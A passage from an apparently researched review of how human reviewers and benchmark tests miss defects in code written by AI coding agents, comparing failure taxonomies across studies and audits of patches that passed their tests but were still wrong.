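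The largest class was omitted logic, with 60 defects. For example, a program might act whenever A is less than B, when it should also have checked that B was less than C. Twenty-three reports involved a failure to reset data after use, and Glass counted nearly all of these as omitted logic too. Eleven involved inadequate requirements. Glass thought programmers were struggling to keep track of how the parts of a large system affected each other, so their code was too simple for the problem it had to solve. In one report, the programmer blamed "insufficient brain power applied during design".

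We can't tell from Glass's figures whether omissions are especially likely to escape detection, because he counted only the defects that survived. If omissions were 10 percent of all the defects that programmers introduced and 30 percent of those that survived, they survived three times as often as the average defect. If they were also 30 percent of those introduced, they survived no more often than average. Basili and Selby, who tried to choose a realistic mix of defects, had 10 omissions among 34, or 29 percent. The programs and definitions differ too much for a proper comparison, but if omissions were a similar share of the defects introduced in the programs Glass studied, they survived about as often as average.

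Glass's study does show that omissions made up a large part of the errors left in two big systems after normal checking, whatever proportion of omissions that checking caught. Omissions could also make up a large part of the errors left in an agent's patches, simply because the agent omits a lot.

### What reviewers report

In workplace reviews, unlike in these experiments, nobody knows how many defects are present. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted 388 findings in industrial reviews and 371 in student reviews. About 20 percent of the industrial findings and 13 percent of the student findings were functional defects. The rest were evolvability defects and false alarms.

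Tests would not reveal the evolvability defects found in the industrial reviews. More than half concerned the code's structure, such as a misplaced function or two pieces of code that did the same job. About a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and roughly a tenth concerned layout.

Reviewers can be good at finding functional defects even if these make up a small share of their findings. The industrial figures work out to roughly eight or nine functional defects per review, even after the programmers had tested their own code. We can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many defects remained. Industrial reviewers also found incomplete features that would not work in every situation, which are similar to missing cases. The students found no such defects, probably because their programs were too small to contain many.

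Review comments are also an incomplete record. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* examined two projects and found that 10 to 22 percent of the changes made during review did not follow from an explicit comment, and that programmers discarded 7 to 35 percent of the comments.

### From small programs to agents' patches

The argument about structural tests carries over to agents because it depends only on code being absent, regardless of who failed to write it. The detection rates carry over much less well, because all the programs in the experiments that Vallespir and colleagues compared had fewer than 500 lines. Programs that small have little room for mistakes like changing how prices appear on one page and forgetting three others.

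Participants also had far more time per line than someone supervising an agent is likely to have. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study spent an average of 2.75 hours on programs that averaged 227 lines, or about 80 lines an hour, and still found only half the defects. At that speed, checking a 1,000-line patch would take more than 12 hours.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. The participants had never seen the programs before, and the code had no comments, which Basili and Selby called a worst case for readers. A reviewer who already knows the code base would have an advantage over them. Most participants in the later experiments were students, and in Basili and Selby's professional group, the most experienced programmers found the most defects.

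It is also unclear whether a defect is as easy to see in an agent's code as in a person's. A programmer who misunderstands a task may write awkward code that alerts a reviewer, while an agent may write equally tidy code whether or not it has understood the task. Many agents' patches also no longer get a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about 59 percent of reviewed pull requests from agents in popular repositories had only AI reviewers.

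### Experiments with people overseeing agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied oversight of a coding agent directly by asking 36 people to complete Python tasks with one. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed the automatic checks before merging, or code that passed them despite a silent defect. The researchers recorded what participants did on screen, where they looked and how confident they were.

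Participants easily found the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks. Others produced no evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some saw such evidence but misinterpreted it. Basili and Selby's testers also overlooked visible failures and overestimated how much they had found.

In earlier interviews with 12 other people, several said they noticed their own lapses only when something went wrong. One described checking a few functions of an agent's work without reading the code. Another said that finding an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it". These accounts suggest that many people start checking only after they see a failure.

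If so, a shift from surface errors to errors of understanding would remove some of those signals, because surface errors often stop the program. However, "silent" and "visible" describe how a defect appears to the user, and a missing case can be either. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people miss defects their tools don't flag, but it doesn't show whether they miss wrong assumptions more often than missing cases.

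*Same Scrutiny, More Time* isolates the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code, so it can't show whether the defects agents make are easier or harder to find.

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 gives human reviewers' miss rates for each class of defect in AI-written code. This is a central gap because the probability model requires those rates. The best available figures for people come from small programs that other people wrote decades ago.

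*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which developers would review agents' changes in four conditions. They would see the changed lines alone, or with the original prompt, a short explanation or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers plan to measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions to accept or reject, and time spent. Seeing the prompt should help reviewers most with misread intent, as with the shop's staff page. To test that, the researchers would need to report defects found separately for each class of error, but they don't list this breakdown among their measures.

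## Studies that classify coding agents' failures

To predict how many defects will get past reviewers, we need to know which mistakes agents make as well as which ones reviewers miss. Researchers study agents' mistakes by giving models programming tasks and classifying the failed attempts. Some of these studies predate today's coding agents, so comparing them with newer ones gives a rough indication of whether the mix of errors has changed.

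### Models that wrote one function at a time

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) studied 333 incorrect Python functions written by the models CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, which then powered GitHub Copilot. Each prompt contained a function's name, its inputs and a short description taken from an open-source project. Two reviewers independently labelled every function, agreed on about 78 percent and settled the rest in discussion with a third reviewer.

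They identified ten patterns. The ones not in the table below are wrong input types, wrong attributes, incomplete code, and code that fitted an example in the prompt too closely.

| Share of labels | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 22.8% | 24.1% | 15.0% |
| Missing corner case | 5.6% | 19.9% | 23.5% |
| Syntax error | 9.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Use of something that does not exist | 5.1% | 14.9% | 10.5% |
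| "Silly mistake", such as identical if and else branches | 14.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| Addition nobody asked for | 6.6% | 6.4% | 11.8% |

Misinterpretation was the most common pattern overall, with 20.77 percent of the labels, which works out to about 31 percent of the incorrect functions. Tambon and colleagues describe the 20.77 percent as a share of the incorrect functions, but it must be a share of labels, because the figures for the ten patterns add up to 100 percent and more than a third of the functions had several labels.

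Codex, the strongest of the three models, had the smallest shares of syntax errors and misinterpretations and the largest share of missing corner cases. However, its share of calls to things that did not exist, which are also surface errors, was twice CodeGen's. So even in this small comparison, the better model's mistakes did not simply shift from syntax to misunderstanding.

Some labels depended on information that was not available to the models. One task was to write a function that checks whether a host name refers to the local machine. Codex's function accepted three standard names for the local machine, and the reviewers labelled this a missing corner case because the project's own function also accepted the machine's network name. However, Codex's function handled one address that the project's function did not.

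Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and programmers. Missing corner cases were the only pattern that respondents rated, on average, as fairly hard to diagnose.

In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) classified 5,072 failures from seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They called a defect a syntax bug if it broke Python's grammar, a runtime bug if the code crashed, and a functional bug if the code ran but gave a wrong result. Syntax bugs were generally the rarest and functional bugs the most common. On the hardest of three sets of programming problems, 1.2 percent of GPT-4's answers had syntax bugs, 7.2 percent had runtime bugs and 39.3 percent had functional bugs.

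That version of GPT-4 came out in late 2023, about two years before Karpathy's post, so syntax errors had stopped being the main problem for the leading models well before he noticed a change. But these models were writing short, self-contained programs, which offer fewer chances than large code bases do to call a function wrongly or break another file.

### Agents compared on the same tasks

Comparing several models on one set of tasks removes some of the differences between studies. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) compared models on tasks from real code bases. The original solutions to these tasks averaged 107 lines across four files. Each agent received a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests would call. The agent's patch then had to pass those tests.

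GPT-5 classified each failed run by reading its last 20 turns, writing a paragraph of reasoning and picking one label. A "wrong solution" was a syntactically valid patch that was incorrect or incomplete, or didn't address the main problem. "Tool use" meant the agent misused its tools, for example when searching or editing files. The table shows each main label's share of all the failures counted for each model.

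| Model | Tasks solved | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Tool use | Ran out of context or got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 11% | 8% | 70% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 37% | 23% | 18% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 19% | 30% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 33% | 26% | 28% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 12% | 23% | 42% | 11% |

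In their text, Deng and colleagues give slightly different figures for Opus 4.1, 35.9 percent wrong solutions and 24.2 percent syntax errors. They conclude that the top models are capable agents that struggle to solve complex problems, while weaker models struggle with syntax, formatting and tools.

Their counts only partly support this. GPT-4o solved about a fifth as many tasks as Opus 4.1, but its mix of failure types was much the same. GPT-5 solved the most tasks and had by far the largest share of tool failures. The data may also be flawed, since the counts include 789 failures for GPT-4o on a set of only 731 tasks.

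Many of these failures, including all of GPT-5's tool failures, would never reach a reviewer because the agent didn't submit a patch. Among the failed patches that agents did submit, 29 percent of GPT-5's and 31 percent of Opus 4.1's were labeled as having syntax errors. If the labels are right, surface errors were still common in the work of leading models in September 2025. But the agents were limited to 50 turns and two dollars per task, and some may have run out before they could repair their code.

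*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 with the same scaffold, SWE-agent, and found almost the opposite. (A scaffold is the software that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands.) GPT-5 rarely failed because of syntax or tools, and over 60 percent of its failures were classified as "instruction following".

Their 48 tasks were much larger. In each, the agent had to take an open-source project from one release to the next, working from the release notes. The original changes averaged 610 lines in 21 files. GPT-5 failed only 38 tasks, so labeling a few of those failures differently would noticeably change the share of each type.

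The instruction-following label is also broader than its name suggests. It applies when an agent misreads, ignores or departs from the release notes or a linked requirement. One set of notes lists eight changes. An agent that understood all eight but left one out could get this label, even though its error was an omission. In SWE-Bench Pro, the same patch would probably count as a wrong solution, because that label includes incomplete solutions.

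Within one family of models, the results do fit Karpathy's description. The smaller versions of GPT-5 had more syntax errors, tool failures and incorrect implementations than the full model. Older OpenAI models more often repeated the same steps or gave up early. But when a run gets stuck before the agent writes much code, it is hard to tell whether the agent understood the task. GPT-5 may have had more failures of understanding partly because its runs got far enough for those failures to appear.

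### Newer models, vague requests and large code bases

Most benchmarks give the agent complete instructions at the start, which leaves little room for the wrong assumptions that Karpathy complained about. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead plays a user who starts with a vague request, then reads the agent's plan, inspects its files and adds requirements over several rounds. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, solved about half of the 75 tasks with full instructions and about a quarter when working with this simulated user.

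GPT 5.5 then examined 287 failed runs by five models and gave each run any of five labels that applied:

- *Technical implementation bug*, about a third of all labels: the agent had understood the requirement but wrote faulty code.
- *Forgotten requirement*, also about a third: the agent never implemented something the user had asked for in an earlier round.
- *Misinterpretation or bad assumption*, about 14 percent: the agent misunderstood a requirement or guessed instead of asking.
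- *Missing user requirement*, about 12 percent: the simulated user never mentioned something the tests required, so the fault probably lay with the benchmark.
- *Regression*, most of the remainder: a new request led the agent to break something that had worked.

Even with vague requests, bad assumptions were less than half as common as forgotten requirements. But the simulated user checked the work after each round and corrected what it noticed, as an attentive reviewer would. The 14 percent includes only the assumptions that survived this checking, and the agents probably made many more. A person who sends one vague request and accepts the first patch would not make these corrections.

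A separate analysis of the same runs suggests that understanding was no longer the main obstacle for the better models. Raghavendra and colleagues divided each task into smaller goals and had another model check which ones the agent's code addressed. By the end of their runs, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90 percent of the goals on average, yet most of their solutions failed the tests.

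Of these studies, *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models have come out since, so even these results don't describe the agents of late 2026. The 100 tasks come from large projects, such as Python itself, that average 2.4 million lines of code. The agents worked from enhancement proposals, documents averaging about 5,000 words in which a project's developers describe a planned change and its overall design. The best agents solved 14 percent of the tasks.

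Peng and colleagues divided each failure among seven categories, most of which are phases of the work. They used fixed rules to detect problems with finding, editing and checking code, and a language model to detect problems with understanding and planning. The table shows two agents' failures, excluding runs that produced no analysable record.

| Share of failures | Opus 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
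|---|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 9% | 1% |
| Planning | 8% | 1% |
| Finding the code to change | 31% | 37% |
| Editing | 23% | 21% |
| Checking the result | 17% | 21% |
| Repairing faults | 12% | 19% |
| Tool use | 0% | 0% |

(Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds here. OpenAI reused the name of its older model for the second one.)

In nearly all the failures in finding code, the agent changed some of the files or modules that needed changing and missed others. These are missing cases, like the shop pages left with the old price format. Almost all the agents changed only 37 to 65 percent of the existing files that the human developers had changed.

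An agent may have a good reason to change different files, so this comparison could exaggerate the problem. However, Peng and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on failure labels. They gave three agents a list of files and a description of the functions, both taken from the human solution. Opus 5's success rate rose from 14 to 34 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 3 to 25 percent. It clearly helped to know where to work, although the function descriptions also gave the agents some information about what to write.

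### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Failures that resemble wrong assumptions or misread intent make up from 1 percent to over 60 percent of the total, depending on the study. Both the lowest and highest figures are for GPT-5.

| Study | What the percentages count | Who chose the labels | Closest class to wrong assumption or misread intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | Labels on incorrect functions | People | Misinterpretation: 15% for Codex |
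| Dou and colleagues | All answers, right or wrong | Scripts, and people with help from GPT-4 | Not separated from faulty logic |
| Deng and colleagues | Failed runs, one label each | GPT-5 | Instruction following: 1% for GPT-5 |
| Le and colleagues | Failed runs, one label each | GPT-5 mini | Instruction following: over 60% for GPT-5 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Labels on failed runs | GPT 5.5 | Misinterpretation or bad assumption: about 14% for five models |
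| Peng and colleagues | Failed runs, divided among causes | Rules and a language model | Understanding the requirements: 9% for Opus 5 in Claude Code |

The studies' categories differ even when their names sound alike. Dou and colleagues count code that crashes on an empty list as a runtime bug, while Tambon's reviewers would probably have called it a missing corner case. If the code returned a wrong answer instead of crashing, Dou and colleagues would have counted it as a functional bug. So a study that reports fewer runtime bugs may have found fewer missing corner cases, even if it doesn't use that category.

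Language models also assign most of the labels in recent studies, and researchers have rarely checked how accurate those labels are. Dou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 incorrect programs. Working alone, it chose the right label 35.7 percent of the time from their 12 main subtypes and 5.2 percent of the time from their most detailed categories. People working without AI chose the right detailed category 91.7 percent of the time. Current models are surely better, but Le and colleagues leave the comparison with human labels to future work. Deng and colleagues rely mainly on an earlier study in which automated labels matched human ones 87 percent of the time.

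SWE-Bench Pro showed its judge, GPT-5, only the last 20 turns of each run. If an agent made a wrong assumption in its first few turns and built on it for the rest of the run, the judge would see the faulty code but not the assumption behind it. A judge might also misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the agent, especially if both are the same model, and blame the failure on something else.

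The scaffold changes the mix too. In Lolbench, Opus 5 attempted the same tasks in Claude Code and in a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and solved 14 percent in each. Misunderstood requirements made up 9 percent of its failures in Claude Code but only about 1 percent in mini-SWE-agent. Either the scaffold affects how well a model understands a proposal, or it affects what the judge can detect in the record of the run. So a difference between two studies may come from their scaffolds rather than their models.

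Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are hard for the models available at the time. As models improve, the tasks get longer and involve more files, so recent studies find more forgotten requirements and missed edits partly because their tasks have more requirements and need edits in more places. Even on a fixed set of tasks, a better model fails on a different and probably harder subset.

The agent studies count only failures that the benchmark's own tests exposed. They leave out patches that pass these tests but are still wrong, which need separate audits. Such patches would be more dangerous in practice, since someone overseeing an agent worries mostly about code that the team accepts.

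### Errors that agents repair before submitting

An agent usually runs its code before a person sees it, which removes some kinds of defect much more effectively than others. Suppose the agent working on the shop's order export calls `write_spreadsheet`, which doesn't exist. When it runs the code, Python gives an error with the name of the missing function and the line that called it. The agent replaces the call with one to a real library and runs the code again. This time the code produces a file, and the agent submits the patch.

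If the agent also copied prices in cents as though they were dollars, running the code would produce no error message. The first version would have had the same mistake, but nobody could have seen the wrong prices until the agent fixed the crash that kept the program from writing the file. Because the shop's owner sees only the submitted patch, the agent seems to the owner to make errors of understanding but no surface errors.

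Dou and colleagues observed this process when they gave 120 of GPT-4's incorrect programs back to it, each with its error message and a list of bug types, and asked it to find the cause and correct the code. If a program had run but given a wrong result, the only error message was that its functionality was incorrect. After one round, no syntax bugs remained. GPT-4 had fully corrected 23 percent of the programs with runtime bugs, and another 46 percent no longer crashed but gave wrong results.

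After one round of feedback, almost half of the crashing programs had functional bugs instead, twice as many as were fixed. The researchers looked for syntax bugs first, then runtime bugs, then functional bugs, and labeled each program with only the first kind they found. Their figures therefore can't show how many of the functional bugs were there from the start and how many GPT-4 introduced while repairing the crashes.

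Few records show what coding agents do before they save a version of the code, because teams normally keep only the finished code. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) published the full history of a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over several weeks, including every test. The history includes transcripts of 25 sessions with 678 user instructions, so it shows errors that Claude made and corrected before saving.

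Claude generated code on 105 occasions, and 14.3 percent of them involved a real error that its own tests later caught. In 7.6 percent the defect was in a test, in 3.8 percent it was in the program's logic, and in 2.9 percent Claude had failed to update a test after changing the program. None of these errors appears in the saved versions, so anyone who studied only those versions, by collecting defects from repositories or running a static analysis tool on finished code, would have missed them.

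The logic defects are only four cases from one project, so the percentages are very uncertain. The results do show that an agent's tests can remove some logic errors as well as surface errors. But the figures cover only what the tests caught, and Claude wrote those tests too. The user once had to explain that the project's reference files were "not ground truth" because they contained errors. Tests that compared the program's output with those files would have treated the errors as correct.

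Leith also checked the factual claims that Claude made to the user. Claude was right 94.3 percent of the time when reporting or verifying a fact, but only 79.4 percent of the time when proposing how to fix a design. The proposals may have been less reliable because they often depend on what the program is for, whereas running the program can settle many factual claims.

Agents don't always catch their own errors. In Lolbench, checking and repair together accounted for about 30 percent of Opus 5's failures in Claude Code and 39 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's in Codex. Of the tests that should have kept passing, 27 percent failed after Opus 5's changes. A few patches that stopped a whole project from building could explain much of this, which would mean that some surface errors were still getting through, but many smaller regressions could also produce the same figure.

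### Changes in shares and changes in numbers

Dou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether errors of understanding became more frequent or only a larger share of all errors. They used 140 tasks from real projects started in 2024 and reported defects as a percentage of all tasks rather than of failures, so readers can compare numbers as well as shares.

| Model | Correct | Syntax bug | Runtime bug | Functional bug | Functional bugs as a share of failures |
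|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 4.3% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 7.1% | 24.3% | 34.3% | 52% |
| Claude 3 | 45.7% | 1.4% | 22.1% | 30.7% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44.3% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 67% |

Functional bugs made up 45 percent of Llama 3's failures and 67 percent of GPT-4's, but the two models produced them at similar rates, in 35.0 and 37.1 percent of tasks. The share rose almost entirely because GPT-4's programs crashed less often. GPT-4 may even have produced fewer functional bugs than Llama 3, since Llama 3's crashing programs may also have contained some that the study's method would have missed.

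The same probably applies to agents. Newer models solve more of the same tasks. With SWE-agent, GPT-4o completed 6 percent of SWE-EVO tasks, GPT-5 21 percent and GPT-5.4 25 percent. None of these studies shows that errors of understanding have become more frequent on comparable work.

Karpathy is therefore probably right that errors of understanding now make up most of the errors an experienced user sees. Better models and agents that run their own code would both raise their share, and so would Karpathy's switch to working mostly through agents, even if the models had stayed the same. The studies don't show a sudden change at the end of 2025, and syntax errors in short programs had been uncommon for some time.

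There is less support for his claim that wrong assumptions are the most common mistake. In the two studies of the newest models, agents more often forgot requirements, missed places that needed changing or wrote faulty code for a requirement they had understood. But benchmarks are a poor test of this claim, because their designers try to remove the gaps that an agent would have to fill with assumptions.

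When Deng and colleagues gave agents only the description of the problem, without the extra requirements and function names, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent and Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, for example because the agent chose a different name for a function. But agents may have failed some of these tasks because they made assumptions that were wrong by any standard. The tests reject both kinds of solution, so the results don't show how often an agent makes a harmful assumption when a user gives it a request as short as "let users export their orders".

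## Audits of patches that passed their tests

A plausible-but-wrong patch passes the available tests but is incorrect. To find them, researchers recheck the patches that a benchmark counted as solutions. They either write stronger tests or compare each patch's behaviour with that of the official fix, the patch that the project's developers accepted.

Many of these audits use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a description of a problem, called an issue, and the code from before the developers fixed it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen, mainly ones the developers wrote alongside their own fix. The developers wrote those tests to show that their fix worked, so they had no reason to anticipate every mistake someone else might make.

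Nafis (2026) notes in *Decided or Open?* that a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. So an audit can find wrong patches among those that passed their tests, but it can't certify that the rest are correct.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) audited 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The system of the same name uses GPT-5 to add tests in two stages.

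In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the official fix and the developers' tests, and writes more tests, including some for unusual inputs. It then loosens any test that depends on incidental details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

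In the second stage, the model alters the official fix to produce subtly faulty versions that still pass the original tests. Language models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the official fix. If a faulty version passes every test so far, GPT-5 writes a new test to reject it. If a harmless version fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it. The votes matched human judgments on 98 of 100 sampled versions.

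One of these faulty versions came from Astropy, an astronomy library. The issue was a request for a file reader to accept commands in any mix of capital and small letters, including the word "NO", which marks a missing value. The faulty version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the existing tests used only the first two spellings.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78 percent. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and the agent dropped from first place to fifth.

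Adding tests for lines that no test had run made little difference. The model's first draft of new tests lowered the agents' scores by 10.3 percentage points on average. Adding tests for the untested lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and using the faulty versions as well increased it to 14.6. The small effect of testing more lines agrees with Basili and Selby's finding that the share of statements people ran did not predict how many defects they found.

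Yu and colleagues repeated the audit on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average. They chose only tasks that at least one agent had solved, which makes the drop larger than it would be on the whole benchmark. Still, the tests for harder tasks are evidently not much better at rejecting wrong patches.

### What the rejected patches got wrong

Two of the researchers independently examined 100 rejected patches, sorted them into six categories and settled their disagreements by discussion.

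| Category | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 47 | Requires two permissions where one should be enough |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | Repairs one way of creating an object and leaves others broken |
| Type mismatch | 7 | Passes on a password without converting it to text |
| Boundary violation | 6 | Turns the valid expression `A[()]` into the invalid `A[]` |
| Off-by-one error | 1 | Looks one place too far along a list of folders |
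| Other | 4 | |

The incomplete fix in the table comes from SymPy, a mathematics library with a class called `Permutation` for reorderings of a list. Programmers can define a specialised version of a class, called a subclass, and expect operations on its objects to return objects of the same subclass. SymPy's code named `Permutation` directly when it created new objects, so it produced ordinary permutations where it should have produced objects of the subclass. The developers replaced the fixed name with a reference to whichever class was in use, both in the main constructor and in the helper methods that create objects. The agent, Bloop, changed part of the main constructor but not the helpers.

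The original tests created permutations in the common ways, but never created subclass objects through the helpers or checked which class an operation returned. The hard-coded class name is correct for an ordinary permutation, so a test could run every line of an unrepaired helper and still get the right result. SWE-ABS added a test that performs operations on subclass objects and checks the class of the result, and Bloop's patch failed it.

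Incomplete fixes and boundary violations are both missing cases, so missing cases make up about 41 percent of the sample. The password example is arguably another, because the patch works for passwords stored as text but not as numbers.

The logic errors are harder to classify as misread intent or ordinary slips. The table's example is the "Save as new" button in Django, a web framework, which copies a record. Django showed the button to users who had permission to change records. According to Yu and colleagues, it should have required permission to add records instead. The agent required both permissions, and no original test covered a user who could add records but not change them. Whether the agent misread the request or made an ordinary slip depends on how clearly the issue said to remove the old condition. The category includes both kinds of error, so these figures don't measure how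 much misread intent gets past tests.

Type mismatches, boundary violations and off-by-one errors made up only 14 percent of the sample, and Yu and colleagues conclude from this that models have largely solved surface-level correctness. The sample can't support that conclusion, because every patch in it had already passed a test suite, which removes most code that crashes, however much of it the agent wrote. Like Glass's defect reports from aircraft software, the sample contains only errors that earlier tests missed.

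*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with several kinds of programming task, describes two categories of bad fix that help explain why narrow tests miss errors. A partial fix repairs only some of the affected places, such as the code that writes one file format but not the code that writes another. A wrong-layer fix treats a symptom but not its cause. Suppose the totals on the shop's order page and invoices ignore discounts because both call the same faulty function. An agent that subtracts the discount on the order page, instead of correcting the function, has made a wrong-layer fix. A test of the order page will pass, but the invoices will still be wrong.

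Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort 100 incorrect patches into categories. Patches with unnecessary changes were the most common, and many others fixed the problem in the wrong layer of the code. However, some of the patches were failed attempts by fairly weak models and the others were bugs that a model had planted, so they don't show how often either kind of patch passes a project's tests.

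### Comparing behaviour with the official fix

Auditors can also look for inputs on which a patch behaves differently from the official fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu's tool PatchDiff, described in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), does this by generating tests that one version passes and the other fails. To rule out tests with unstable results, it runs each version 20 times and records a difference only if one version passes every time.

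*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, revisits the counts from PatchDiff. The researchers who built this tool examined 877 passing patches from three systems. SWE-bench had run only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of the developers' existing tests, 68 of the patches failed, so finding these defects required no new tests.

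PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of those had passed all of the developers' tests. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 are typical of all 260, between about 74 and 246 of the flagged patches are wrong, or 8 to 28 percent of all 877, depending on how many of the undecided patches are wrong.

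Some patches also receive the wrong result because of errors in the program that extracts passes and failures from a benchmark's test logs. UTBoost, an earlier system by two of the SWE-ABS researchers and others, corrected this program. According to Wu and colleagues, the correction alone changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### Auditing each patch against its request

SWE-ABS writes its tests without looking at the agents' patches, so the tests can only target anticipated errors. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines each patch individually. An AI auditor breaks the request into separate requirements, reads the patch, and writes a test for any requirement the patch seems to violate. The official fix must pass the test, and the patch must fail it. A second AI, the reviewer, then checks that the request calls for the tested behaviour.

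Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing patches by recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and rejected 34.4 percent. The rate varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE supplied nearly two thirds of the patches, so it largely determines the overall figure. Its rejection rate was high even though it uses handwritten tests to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from developers' patches. A likely reason is that its tasks are longer. A request with 20 requirements gives both the agent and the test writer more chances to miss one. The models also differed, since the patches for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro all came from GPT-5.6.

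Some of the defects were obvious. In one SWE-bench Pro task, GPT-5.6 had to make Navidrome, a music server, store the locations of each album's image files. According to the request, the database needed a new column for them. GPT-5.6 wrote code that used the column but left out the script that creates it, so the program could not save the locations. The benchmark graded the patch with a single test, which checked that the program detected a file called `cover.jpg` in a folder, a step that doesn't involve the database. Navidrome's own tests failed on the patch with an error that named the missing column, but the benchmark did not run those tests.

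In another task, from DeepSWE, agents added a new way of storing cookies to httpx, a library for web requests. The instructions said that the new store should work wherever the library already accepted cookies. Forty-two patches passed the official tests, which supplied the store only when setting up a client. Nine of the 42 crashed in the same way when a program passed the store with a single request, a case that both the agents and the test writers had missed.

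Both defects are omissions that caused errors as soon as execution reached them. Tests therefore miss some failures that raise errors as well as silent ones, and running more of a project's existing tests would catch some of them with little extra effort.

### When the stronger test is wrong

A stronger test may require something that isn't in the issue. One SWE-ABS task came from pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it displayed certain kinds of data. The official fix shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and GPT-5 wrote a test that rejected anything longer. The issue didn't include that limit, so the test would have failed correct patches.

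Yu and colleagues looked for over-strict tests in all 500 tasks, found them in 53, and revised or removed them before reporting their main results. Without those 53 tasks, the audit rejects 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent of the total instead of 19.8 percent. The corrected tasks account for 11 percent of the benchmark but 23 percent of the rejections, which may mean that some over-strict tests remained. Wu and colleagues point out that 10.6 percent (53 in 500) is the share of tasks with a faulty test, though Yu and colleagues call it a false-rejection rate. The share of correct patches that the audit rejects could be higher or lower.

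A patch that differs from the official fix is not necessarily defective either. An older study that Wu and colleagues review used generated tests to re-examine 257 patches that people had labelled correct. The tests flagged 16. On closer inspection, ten were wrong and six were false alarms. Some of the false alarms arose because the official fix was itself imperfect.

Yao and colleagues address the problem by dividing the official fix's untested behaviour into what the request states, what it implies, and what is incidental. A patch must have the stated behaviour and need not have the incidental behaviour. Implied behaviour is harder to judge because readers disagree about what a request implies, so Yao and colleagues use the models themselves as a guide. If more than half of the models leave out something that the request doesn't state, the researchers attribute the omission to the request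 and don't count the patch as wrong.

In one such case, agents added alerts to Updo, a program that monitors websites. After two successful checks in a row, Updo should report that the site has recovered and include a count of successes. The official fix resets the count before sending the report, so the report shows 0. With all seven passing patches, it shows 2, which is at least as sensible. The request didn't specify which number to use. Yao and colleagues found similarly unclear requests in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

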